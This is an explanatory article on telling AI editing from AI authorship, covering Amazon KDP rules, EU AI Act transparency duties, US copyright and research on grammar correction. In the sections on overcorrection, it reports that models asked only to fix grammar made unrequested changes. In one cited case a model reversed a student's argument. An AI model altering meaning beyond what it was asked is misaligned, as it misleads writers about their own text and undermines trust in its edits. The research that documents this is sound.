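# Telling AI editing from AI authorship in co-written text

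## What counts as editing and what counts as writing

The final wording or content of co-written text comes partly from a person and partly from a language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, a student might ask the model to fix the grammar in an essay, or a columnist might ask it to cut a column from 1,100 words to 800. A teacher or editor may then have to decide whether the result is still the writer's own work, and the writer may have to declare what the model did.

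*Assistive editing* means that a model changes a person's text but keeps its claims, structure and voice, as when it corrects a comma. *Substantive generation* means that the model supplies wording or content that the person did not, as when it writes an essay from a one-line request. Much of what people do with these programs falls between these two. A thorough rewrite, for instance, can keep every claim and replace nearly every word.

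### Why a correction is new text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which their example model puts 44% on "all", 33% on "the", 15% on "your" and 8% on "that". A program picks one of these, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a stop signal or the reply reaches a length limit. The program often draws the token at random according to the probabilities, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, so the same request can produce different replies.

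A language model corrects a text the same way it writes one, by generating every word in order. It takes the instruction and the draft as input and, unlike a human copy editor, has to reproduce even the sentences it leaves unchanged. Most of the new words match the old ones because the draft makes them by far the most probable continuation. Where the draft has a mistake, the instruction makes a different word more probable.

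In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation page *Predicted Outputs*, one field in a few lines of code needs a new name, and the model writes out the whole passage again to change that one line. Developers can speed this up by submitting the old text as a guess at the new one.

When a model returns a corrected essay, it has produced every word, including the words the writer picked, so producing the words doesn't establish authorship. A party's *contribution to wording* is therefore the share of the final words and sentences that the party chose. Words the model carried over from the writer's draft count as the writer's.

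Regeneration also means that any word can change, even if nobody asked for the change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with edits that can be exactly reversed, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original document. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models tested, scored 96.8 out of 100 after one round trip. After ten, the top three models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. These tasks are far harder than proofreading, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so a grammar check shouldn't be expected to lose that much of an essay. But it can introduce unrequested changes in the same way, because the model regenerates the text.

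In principle, a model with the right tools can make a targeted change, for example by search-and-replace, and leave the rest of the file alone. Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. The models did slightly worse with the tools than without them, and they still mostly wrote out whole files again.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer service up to July 2025. About two-thirds of the messages about writing asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, and the rest asked for something new.

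That figure slightly overstates how much of the writing help was editing. Requests to edit or critique supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages and translation 4.5%, together just over half of the 28.1% that concerned writing. The share reaches two-thirds only if it includes a category that combines summaries with generated arguments, and an argument written on request is hardly an edit. A safer estimate is probably between half and two-thirds.

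Editing is also a common use of AI at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 175,000 prompts to Microsoft's office chatbot from one week in February 2026, and almost a quarter asked for edits to text. The sample excludes AI features that act directly inside a document. In earlier data from the same source, covering June to September 2025, the share of prompts asking to refine content rose from under 22% to 28.5%, while the share asking for new content stayed flat.

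"Editing" in such counts includes many kinds of change. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote stories with access to an AI tool. Of their requests to the tool, 38% were for editing, 30% for drafts and only 3% for spelling or grammar checks. The editing requests included condensing and restructuring, which can change a text much more than a spelling check does. We therefore need to know more exactly what the user asked for to know what happened to the text.

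### Four operations on one sentence

An *operation* is what the user asked the model to do to the text. Four cover most cases: fixing grammar, rewriting, translating and summarising. Take this draft sentence:

"The committee have delayed the vote because members was not agree about costs."

| Operation | The request | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar fix | Repair the errors and change nothing else | The committee has delayed the vote because members did not agree about costs. |
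| Rewrite | Say the same thing in other words | Disagreement over costs has led the committee to postpone its vote. |
| Translation | Say the same thing in another language | Le comité a reporté le vote parce que ses membres n'étaient pas d'accord sur les coûts. |
| Summary | Give the main point in fewer words | Vote delayed over costs. |

The grammar fix replaces two words out of thirteen. One replacement corrects "was not agree", which is an error in any standard variety of English. The other makes the verb after "committee" singular, though British writers often use a plural there. Even the lightest operation can therefore involve a choice the writer might not have made.

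The rewrite keeps only "the", "committee", "vote" and "costs" from the draft. It puts the reason first. It also loses the members: a reader of the new sentence can no longer be sure that the people who disagreed sat on the committee at all. (A later section, on comparing a draft with the finished text, puts numbers on the distance between such versions.)

The translation keeps almost all of the English draft's claim but none of its words, except "vote", which is also a French word. French normally requires a determiner before "membres", and "ses membres" (its members) suggests the whole membership, while "des membres" would have meant some of them. The English draft didn't specify which.

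The summary leaves out the committee and the disagreement, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that holding the vote costs too much. People normally summarise pages rather than single sentences, and the choice of what to keep matters much more in a longer text.

The verb in a request doesn't reliably show whether the model is editing or writing. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts students' messages to ChatGPT, has a category for messages in which the student supplies text and wants it transformed, with no new content. In one example, the student asks ChatGPT to "reword" a passage and to add that $11,000 went on food, decorations, tent rentals and hired help. This adds new facts to the text, but the student supplied them. Another student asks ChatGPT to reword a tangled sentence about two enemies who have to talk to each other so that it makes "more sense". The model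 has to guess what the student meant, and if the guess improves on the student's idea, some of the content comes from the model.

None of these results divides neatly into human words and machine words. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. Text is heterogeneous if a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, so that there is a boundary and each word has one author. It is homogeneous if a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, which mixes the person's ideas with the model's phrasing in every sentence. The committee rewrite is homogeneous. It would make little sense to label "postpone" as the model's and "costs" as the writer's and then count the words in each group, because both words express the writer's claim.

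### Words, content and who answers

Asking whether the rewritten sentence is "still the writer's" combines three questions: who chose the words, who supplied the content, and who is responsible for the sentence if, say, the committee never delayed anything. A party's *contribution to content* is the share of the claims, arguments, facts and structure that came from that party. In the rewrite, the model chose most of the words, but the writer supplied the content and is responsible for the sentence.

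Long before AI, the person who chose a text's words was not always the person responsible for its content. A newspaper's copy editor changes a reporter's words, but the reporter supplies the facts and answers complaints about the story. A ghostwriter may choose nearly every word of a memoir about a life that someone else lived and will have to defend in interviews.

The sociologist Erving Goffman named some of these roles. The *animator* utters the words, the *author* composes them, and the *principal* is the one whose position they express. Writing about the plagiarism scandal over Melania Trump's convention speech, the anthropologist Susan Blum calls the speechwriter the author and the speaker both animator and principal. She adds that the principal is also whoever stands to benefit, in that case Donald Trump. In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal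 (2026) apply the scheme to academic work written with AI and rename the author the "designer".

Goffman defines the author as the person who selects both the sentiments and the words. This definition is too coarse for co-written text, where the two often come from different sources. For example, William Seward drafted a closing passage for Abraham Lincoln's first inaugural address that called on "the guardian angel of the nation", and Lincoln changed this to "the better angels of our nature". The thought began with Seward, but Lincoln wrote the final words and had to stand behind them.

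Political speechwriting separates writing the words from answering for them so firmly that it can be an offence for a speechwriter to claim authorship. Mapes, in *The Language Work of Speechwriters*, repeats the story that George W. Bush's White House supposedly fired David Frum for saying he had written the phrase "axis of evil".

Responsibility for a text also differs in kind from wording and content. Several people can contribute wording and content, and at least in principle someone can estimate each person's share from drafts and records. Responsibility comes from a signature or byline and the publisher's customs. A columnist who signs a piece is responsible for all of it, including a sentence the copy editor added.

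In two newspaper cases from the summer of 2026, people disagreed about which question matters. Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on journalism, describes both in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing* (Tofel, 2026). The *Financial Times* appended a note to an article by a Harvard professor who had broken its rules by using AI to condense his own work. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page defended an opinion piece published under the name of the investor Stanley Druckenmiller after it came out that AI had helped to write it. Both articles had a named person to answer for them, and the professor had also supplied his own content. The rule he broke concerned how the final wording was produced. Tofel would ask writers to disclose substantive editing but not copy editing, though he grants that the difference is "more nearly a continuum than a dichotomy". The next section discusses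 which rule to adopt.

### Two opposite cases

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) begins with two students. One develops an essay over twenty turns with a model and types every word of the final text, but the model proposed the central thesis and restructured the key paragraphs. The other sets every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model only to type the text.

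The student who typed the essay chose the wording but got much of the content from the model, while the student who dictated the essay supplied much of the content and left the wording to the model. Both students put their names on the work and are responsible for it. A teacher who looks only for machine-like phrasing will tend to pass the typed essay and suspect the dictated one, which is the wrong way round if the assignment was meant to test whether students can build an argument.

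Some academics worry more about AI doing the thinking than the phrasing. Most of the professors interviewed for *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) saw little harm in using AI to polish language, particularly for people writing in a second language, and one objected to having ChatGPT "think for me". But another was content to let it write a third of an introduction, as long as this was a first draft to be revised. Used this way, the model influences the content from an early stage, however much the professor revises afterwards.

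Real conversations look more like dictation than like the typed essay. Kim and colleagues analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on writing, planning, programming and data analysis. People did 75–89% of the goal-setting, depending on the task, and the models did 96–99% of the execution. But people can set a goal without supplying content. Someone who asks for "an essay in favour of postponing the vote", for example, has contributed no argument for postponing it.

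The committee sentence can arise in either way. A writer might ask a model why the vote might have slipped, be told that members probably disagreed about costs, and then type "The committee have delayed the vote because members was not agree about costs." The writer chose all the wording, mistakes included, but the explanation came from the model. Or the writer might dictate three notes (vote delayed, committee split, costs) and get back "Disagreement over costs has led the committee to postpone its vote." The model produced exactly the same sentence when it rewrote the writer's full draft, so the finished sentence doesn't show whether the writer supplied a draft or only notes.

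## Choosing a rule for where editing ends

Not every reader needs to know whether the committee sentence came from a full draft or from three notes. A teacher does, because she wants to find out what a student can do, but a newspaper reader may only want to know that somebody checked the facts. Amazon, the European Union, the US Copyright Office and scientific journals have all had to separate editing from writing, and they use different tests: who wrote the first version, how much the model changed, who determined the expression, or who takes responsibility for the result. The same text can therefore count as edited by AI under one test and written by AI under another.

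### Who wrote the first version

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), bases its rule on who created the text. Its *Content Guidelines* call text "AI-generated" if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Text is "AI-assisted" if the author created it and then used AI to edit, check or otherwise improve it. Authors have to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations whenever they publish a book or republish one with changes, but they don't have to mention AI assistance.

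This test is attractive because nobody has to measure anything. An author knows whether the page was blank when the model started work. The clause about substantial edits closes a loophole. Without it, someone could generate a novel, change the names and some adjectives, and call it their own writing. A first draft also usually settles what the text is about, what order things come in and what gets left out, and most later editing stays within those choices.

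But the test doesn't depend on how much the text changes after the first draft. Suppose a model drafts a chapter of 1,000 words and the author replaces 900 of them. Under KDP's definition, the chapter is AI-generated. If the author drafts the chapter and the model replaces 900 words, it is AI-assisted, because "otherwise improve" has no upper limit. The author therefore has to declare the first chapter, which has 100 words from the model, but not the second, which has 900.

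KDP also treats brainstorming with a model as assistance, provided the author ultimately creates the text. A novelist could take the plot, characters and ending from a model, write every sentence, and not have to declare any use of AI.

A translation by an AI tool counts as AI-generated, even if the author wrote every sentence of the original. This makes sense if a translation is a new text whose first version came from the tool, but then it's hard to see why a thorough rewrite isn't also a new text.

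It can also be unclear which version came first. A writer types a paragraph, the model extends it, the writer cuts half, and the model smooths what remains. Someone applying the test has to choose a unit (the book, the chapter, the sentence), and KDP's definitions don't specify one. Amazon can ask an author for more information and remove a book that breaks its guidelines, but the finished text rarely shows the order of these steps, so the classification depends heavily on the author's honesty.

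### How much the model changed

The EU's AI Act bases its rule on how the AI changes the text. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or manipulated. Two exemptions matter for co-written text. Providers needn't mark output when the system performs an assistive function for standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

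The marks are meant to let people distinguish synthetic content from other content, mainly to prevent deception. Correcting a comma doesn't deceive anyone, and if every spell-checked email carried a mark, readers would learn very little from it.

The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) explain how to apply the exemptions. Standard editing prepares existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing stops being standard when material changes affect the content's "meaning, style or intent". Content that mixes human and AI material also counts as synthetic, so a partly human text can still need a mark. If a system can both write and correct text, the exemption covers only its minor corrections. In practice, the provider of a general chatbot has to distinguish correcting grammar from writing an essay for each request.

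For text, the European Commission gives these examples:

- No mark: grammar correction, spellchecking, linguistic and minor stylistic polishing that leaves substance, meaning, style and messaging alone, and AI translations.
- Mark: summaries, and paraphrases or rewrites that change style, structure and meaning beyond minor correction.

The committee rewrite could be classified either way. "Disagreement over costs has led the committee to postpone its vote" changes the structure and style of the draft but hardly changes its meaning. Under the general definition, which lists "meaning, style *or* intent", the change in style is enough to take the rewrite beyond standard editing. But the example describes rewrites that change style, structure *and* meaning, and on a strict reading this one doesn't. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of what counts as substantial, so two careful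 people could probably disagree about a case like this.

The consultation draft that the European Commission (2026) issued in May listed AI translations among the changes that require marking, but the final version, issued two months later, listed them as exempt. Readers should be careful with secondary summaries, because a table in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide from August, still follows the draft and lists translations as not exempt.

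Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). Both dates have now passed, so the duty covers old and new systems. The extension never applied to Article 50(4), which concerns those who publish AI text.

In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved the text of the guidelines but postponed formal adoption until every language version existed, and said the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, so they have probably taken effect.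 Either way, they are an interpretation of the Act, which remains the binding text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary document separate from the Act, covers how to mark a text. As Orrick summarises it, plain text of more than 200 tokens should carry an imperceptible watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document should also carry signed metadata. Under the code, shorter text doesn't need a watermark, because current methods can't reliably embed one. The committee sentence would therefore go unmarked however it was produced, as would most rewritten emails of a paragraph or two. Companies that don't comply with the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice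 as Adequate*.

The main weakness of a test based on the amount of change is that a small change can matter more than a large one. If a model turned "did not agree" into "agreed" in the corrected draft, "The committee has delayed the vote because members did not agree about costs," it would alter only three words but reverse the claim. A good translation replaces nearly every word and keeps the meaning. The Commission avoids the worst of this problem by looking at meaning and style instead of counting words, but the test then requires a judgement about meaning and no longer looks objective.

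Editing also has no natural stopping point. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Stephen Turner (2026), who teaches at the University of Virginia, lists kinds of AI help, from fixing a typo through correcting grammar, shortening a sentence, tightening an argument and reorganising paragraphs to suggesting the argument and generating a whole discussion section. Almost everyone accepts the first and most people reject the last, at least in research papers. Each step between them is small, so people who agree about both ends can still draw the line in different places.

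Another problem is that the test compares the output with the input, no matter who wrote the input. Someone could have one model write an essay and a second correct its grammar. The second model makes only minor changes, so its provider doesn't have to mark the text, even though a human wrote none of it. The first provider should have marked it, but a person who sees only the second exchange can't know that.

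### Who determined the expression

Copyright law protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. US law also requires a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office applied both principles to AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*. It concluded that authors don't lose their copyright by using AI as a tool, but that copyright doesn't cover material whose expression the AI determined. For works that mix human and AI-generated material, the Office assesses the person's contribution case by case.

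A request to a model is usually not enough. In the Office's view, prompts mostly convey ideas, and with current technology they don't give the user sufficient control over how the system expresses them. One piece of evidence is that the same prompt can produce quite different outputs. Revising the prompt many times doesn't help either. The Office compares this to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any of them.

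Someone who starts from their own draft has a stronger claim to authorship. The Office holds that if a person puts their own copyrightable work into an AI system and that work remains perceptible in the output, the person is the author of at least that portion. It gives the example of a hand-drawn sketch that the artist Kris Kashtanova had an AI system turn into a realistic image. The Office registered the human drawing that was still visible in the result, but not what the system had added. Applied to text, this rule would protect almost all of an essay after a grammar fix. After a thorough rewrite, it would protect whatever was still recognisable of the writer's phrasing and arrangement.

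People can also earn copyright protection by creatively arranging or changing what a model has generated. *Wired* reported in April 2024 that the writer Elisa Shupe had registered a novel made largely with ChatGPT. The registration covered her selection, coordination and arrangement of the text, but not the individual sentences. An author who heavily reworks a generated chapter may own copyright in the reworking but still have to declare the chapter as AI-generated on Amazon's KDP.

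In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register an image with his AI system as its only author. Because the application named no human author, the ruling doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute to a mixed work, such as a co-written text.

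I'd expect the drawing example to travel badly to prose.

A sketch's outline stays visible in the finished image, but a paraphrase preserves no such outline of the draft. The committee rewrite keeps four words from the draft, and nobody could claim copyright in those.

The test is also a poor guide to who did the thinking, as opposed to who owns the text. A student who takes a thesis from a model and types the essay has determined all of the expression, and copyright law permits borrowing an idea. A writer who dictates every point to a model in detail may own little of the result. Sufficiently detailed instructions about wording surely become wording, though, and the Copyright Office allows that future systems might give users enough control through prompts alone to count as authors.

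### Who takes responsibility

The last test is whether somebody has examined the text, stands behind it and will answer for its mistakes. If so, it may not matter much whether a model wrote it.

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires a visible disclosure on AI-generated or manipulated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system for professional purposes, must make the disclosure. They are exempt if two conditions hold: a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

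The European Commission's standard for review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance deliberately and, at minimum, check the facts. A spellcheck, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish contact details where readers can easily find them.

The exception no longer applies if a model makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. An editor who approves an article and then has a model cut it by a third, without reading the shorter version, should label it.

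These labelling rules can seem at odds with the marking rules. A newspaper may publish a fully AI-generated summary of a council decision without a label if an editor has checked it and the publisher takes responsibility. But the AI provider must still mark the text, as Orrick notes, so the summary can carry a hidden watermark and no visible notice. Providers don't have to mark translations, but an unreviewed AI translation on a matter of public interest apparently needs a label, since the Commission's examples of text exempt from labelling include an AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed. Newspapers can be stricter with themselves, as the *Financial Times* was with its Harvard professor.

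Scientific journals use responsibility to decide who can be an author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, in refusing to list AI tools as authors. The committee refuses because a tool can't take responsibility for the work. This rule doesn't, by itself, limit how much of the paper a model may write.

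The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) takes the idea further and doesn't require authors to disclose AI use. Turner reports the reasoning of its editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz: authors remain responsible for whatever they publish, and AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section. Turner adds an argument from the editor's desk. A disclosure doesn't help anyone check whether the results support the conclusions, and editors and reviewers have to examine the evidence and the references either way. (How well disclosures work in general is a matter for a later section.)

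Yet Turner requires disclosure from students, and admits this is awkward. Students write to develop abilities they don't yet have, so their teacher needs to know what they practised. A student can sign a generated essay, check every fact in it and accept the blame for any error, and still have learned nothing about building an argument. The most serious objection to relying on responsibility alone is that it establishes who answers for a text but not who did the work. Signing is also easy, and unless somebody checks that the signatory has examined the text, taking responsibility can mean no more than adding a name.

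### Whether a model can be an author

This is now an open dispute in mathematics, because models produce proofs that people would once have built careers on. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), a community statement endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reserves authorship for humans. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026) reports that OpenAI instead signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

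OpenAI did this with its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. After Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Unlike a model, a company can at least answer for a paper, but readers can't learn from its name who understood the proof or whom to ask about a gap in it.

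Authorship is no easier to assign in smaller cases. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Dahlgren gives the example of another Erdős problem, number 1196. The model GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Liam Price wrote the prompt, and various experts verified the result. The model is the best candidate for author if authorship means having found the proof, but if it means being able to vouch for the proof, the experts have a better claim than Price.

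Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof can deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, from a newsletter on mathematics and AI, replies that affirming the humanity of authorship is a political statement, not a strict deduction from a universal concept of the author. That seems right, and it explains why neither side can refute the other. An author's name on a paper has traditionally given credit for the work and identified someone to answer for it, and with human authors the two normally go together. Listing Claude as an author tells readers who composed the proof, but nobody answers for the paper unless a person or company separately accepts that role.

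### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to the four operations, assuming the writer supplied a complete draft. The copyright row extends the Office's reasoning from drawings to text.

| Test | Grammar fix | Rewrite | Translation | Summary | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first version (KDP) | AI-assisted | AI-assisted | AI-generated | Unclear: could be an edit or a new text | Learning, if ideas count too |
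| How much the model changed (Article 50(2)) | No mark | Mark if style, structure and meaning change | No mark | Mark | Informing readers |
| Who determined the expression (US copyright) | Writer keeps protection | Protection only where the draft's expression still shows | Original protected; the model's own word choices are not | Protection only for phrasing and arrangement that survive | Copyright |
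| Who takes responsibility (Article 50(4), journals) | Whoever signs | Whoever reviews and signs | Whoever reviews and signs | Whoever reviews and signs | Accountability |

Only the grammar fix is treated much the same under every rule. KDP requires an author to declare an AI translation but not a thorough rewrite, while the EU may require a provider to mark the rewrite but not the translation. KDP's rule depends on where a text came from, and the EU's depends on whether the model changed what the text conveys.

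The table also doesn't show that the four tests leave out who supplied the ideas, a gap that matters most to teachers. The student who typed an essay whose thesis came from a model passes all four, because the student wrote the first version, no model altered it, and both the expression and the responsibility are the student's. The student who dictated every goal and constraint to a model does much worse, because the model wrote the first version and generated new text, and the student's instructions may not earn copyright. Only the responsibility test treats the two students alike.

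A teacher who wants to assess reasoning therefore can't copy any of these rules unchanged. The KDP test comes closest, because a student who has to produce a draft before using a model must do at least some of the work alone. But the teacher would have to reverse its treatment of brainstorming and count a thesis or outline from a model as the model's contribution. A language teacher might reasonably do the opposite, allowing borrowed ideas but forbidding even a grammar fix, because students are there to practise grammar.

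Other people may need several rules at once. A novelist might write a fantasy novel in English, have a model translate it into French and sell the translation through KDP in the EU. The novelist has to tell Amazon that the translation is AI-generated. The model's provider needn't mark it, and the novelist needn't label it, because a fantasy novel doesn't inform the public about matters of public interest. Under the US approach, copyright would cover the novelist's story as it appears in the French, but not the model's French phrasing. If the translation turns a harmless remark about a real person into a libel, the novelist will receive the complaint.

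## Checking grammar fixes and rewrites

A student who asks a model to fix the grammar in an essay may get a rewrite instead, and several of the rules in the previous section treat corrections and rewrites differently. To tell which one the student received, we have to compare the result with the draft, and we need a standard for what a correction may change.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) distinguishes *minimal edits*, which make only the changes needed to remove errors, from *fluency edits*, which go further and make the text read as if a native speaker wrote it. In the committee sentence, changing "was not agree" to "did not agree" is a minimal edit. Changing "delayed" to "postponed" would be a fluency edit, since nothing was wrong with "delayed".

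A plain request for correction tends to produce both grammar fixes and rewrites. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) compares several levels of editing and separates unrestricted correction by a chatbot model from an expert's minimal corrections. According to the paper, models asked simply to correct a text routinely mix necessary fixes with changes that are matters of taste.

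Researchers measure this by comparing a model's changes with those of human annotators. *Precision* is the share of the model's changes that the annotators also made. *Recall* is the share of the annotators' changes that the model made. The usual score combines them:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The formula gives precision more weight because researchers consider a wrong correction worse than a missed error. A model with 60% precision and 40% recall scores 55, while one with 40% precision and 60% recall scores 43. Low precision is the usual sign of *overcorrection*, changing text that was already correct.

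Annotators also miss errors, so these scores slightly exaggerate the problem. Staruch and colleagues used a model to fix the spacing in three standard collections of corrected sentences, and it made other changes to 6–8% of the sentences. In the samples they checked, 72–81% of those changes fixed real errors the annotators had missed.

### Why models overcorrect

Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection to how a model is trained, first to predict the next word and then to follow instructions. This training gives it a lot of freedom in how it phrases a reply. Both stages push it towards fluent text, so it may replace a correct but unusual phrase with a more common one to which it assigns a higher probability. It will therefore probably change a writer's own turns of phrase more often than their clichés.

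Good writers may also get a higher share of useless changes, because a model prone to making changes will make them whether or not the draft needs them. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on several collections of English sentences. In a collection with many errors, 52% of the model's changes matched the annotators', compared with only 20% in the collection with the fewest errors.

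Stronger models can overcorrect too. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on fixing bugs in programs for which the researchers knew the smallest possible repair. GPT-5.5, at its high setting, solved 82% of the tasks on the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were over four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7's. The result suggests that a model's skill at finding errors is a poor predictor of how much it will change unnecessarily, although fixing a program is different from fixing an essay.

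### Eighty-six essays from before ChatGPT

Overcorrection can change an argument as well as its wording. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft, which gave the researchers a record of how people revise their own work without a model. They then gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of request:

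- **General:** revise the essay.
- **Minimal:** make only necessary corrections, according to the paper's main text.
- **Grammar:** revise the essay for grammar.
- **Completion:** finish the essay from its first paragraph.
- **Expansion:** add detail and depth.

In the main comparison, the models also saw the expert's comments.

The researchers measured changes in meaning by turning each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The students' own revisions shifted the embeddings slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in one direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. Completion and expansion produced the largest shifts, as we'd expect from requests for new text. For general revisions, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku moved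 them least.

The shared direction of the changes is more worrying than their size. Different drafts contain different mistakes, so corrections shouldn't push all the essays the same way. The researchers interpreted the models' edits as pushing the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

In general revisions, the models also changed the style, using 40–60% fewer pronouns and 57–90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The drop in pronouns meant the revised texts had fewer arguments from personal experience.

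In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument against self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Neither phrase contains a grammatical error. Haiku changed the first to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It seems to have replaced two informal words with formal ones and swapped their order, which turned the student's reason for rejecting the cars into a reason for accepting them. The new sentence still concludes that America isn't ready, which no longer follows. Haiku also removed "perhaps" and added a prediction that the tension over the cars would last until production costs fell.

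### How much the expert's comments explain

The models' instructions make some of these results less surprising. The "minimal" request told them to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This limits the length but not the number of changes, so the results for "minimal" edits are results for rewrites.

The expert's comments are a bigger complication because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that is given these comments and asked to revise for grammar has conflicting instructions, and if it adds an argument, it may be following the comments. The prediction about production costs could have come from one of them.

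Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the requests without the comments. The table shows the average shift in meaning for two of the models. The two embedding programs use different scales, so only rows that use the same program can be compared.

| Request | Expert's comments | Embedding program | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Yes | Gemini | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Grammar | No | Gemini | 0.012 | 0.013 |
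| Grammar | No | MiniLM | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| "Minimal" (a rewrite) | Yes | MiniLM | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| "Minimal" (a rewrite) | No | MiniLM | 0.347 | 0.240 |

Without the comments, the shift from a grammar request fell by about two-thirds, to about a fifth of the shift from a rewrite for GPT-5 mini and about a ninth for Gemini. For rewrites, the comments made no consistent difference. A student who pastes in an essay and asks only for better grammar should therefore expect much less distortion than the paper's headline finding suggests, though asking for a rewrite is still likely to cause a lot.

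Still, a small shift in an essay's embedding doesn't prove that its claims stayed the same. Swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses a conclusion but would probably barely change a whole essay's embedding. Conversely, in one of the paper's samples, a student's own revision added a thesis and a new argument about lost jobs but left most of the old sentences alone. Embeddings can show how a model tends to change essays, but they can't rule out that it changed the claims in a particular one.

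Another limitation is that the students were revising their arguments, so their work is a fair human benchmark for a general revision but an odd one for a grammar fix. A copy editor correcting the same drafts would be a better benchmark for grammar fixes, but the study didn't include one.

### A trial with 100 writers

The same paper describes a separate experiment in which researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which the second group could use however they liked.

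Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people who wrote alone. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them.

The researchers randomised access to the model but not how much people used it. People with weak opinions about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and their essays would have been more neutral even without it. Heavy use here also meant having the model generate much of the essay, so the trial provides evidence about substantive generation but very little about grammar fixes.

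### Reducing overcorrection

Users can reduce overcorrection by asking for minimal edits. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, compared a plain request to fix grammar and spelling with one that told the model to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase. The stricter request raised the F0.5 score of six of the seven models they tested by 1–11 points, but it also cut recall by 6–22 points. The models left more good text alone but missed more errors.

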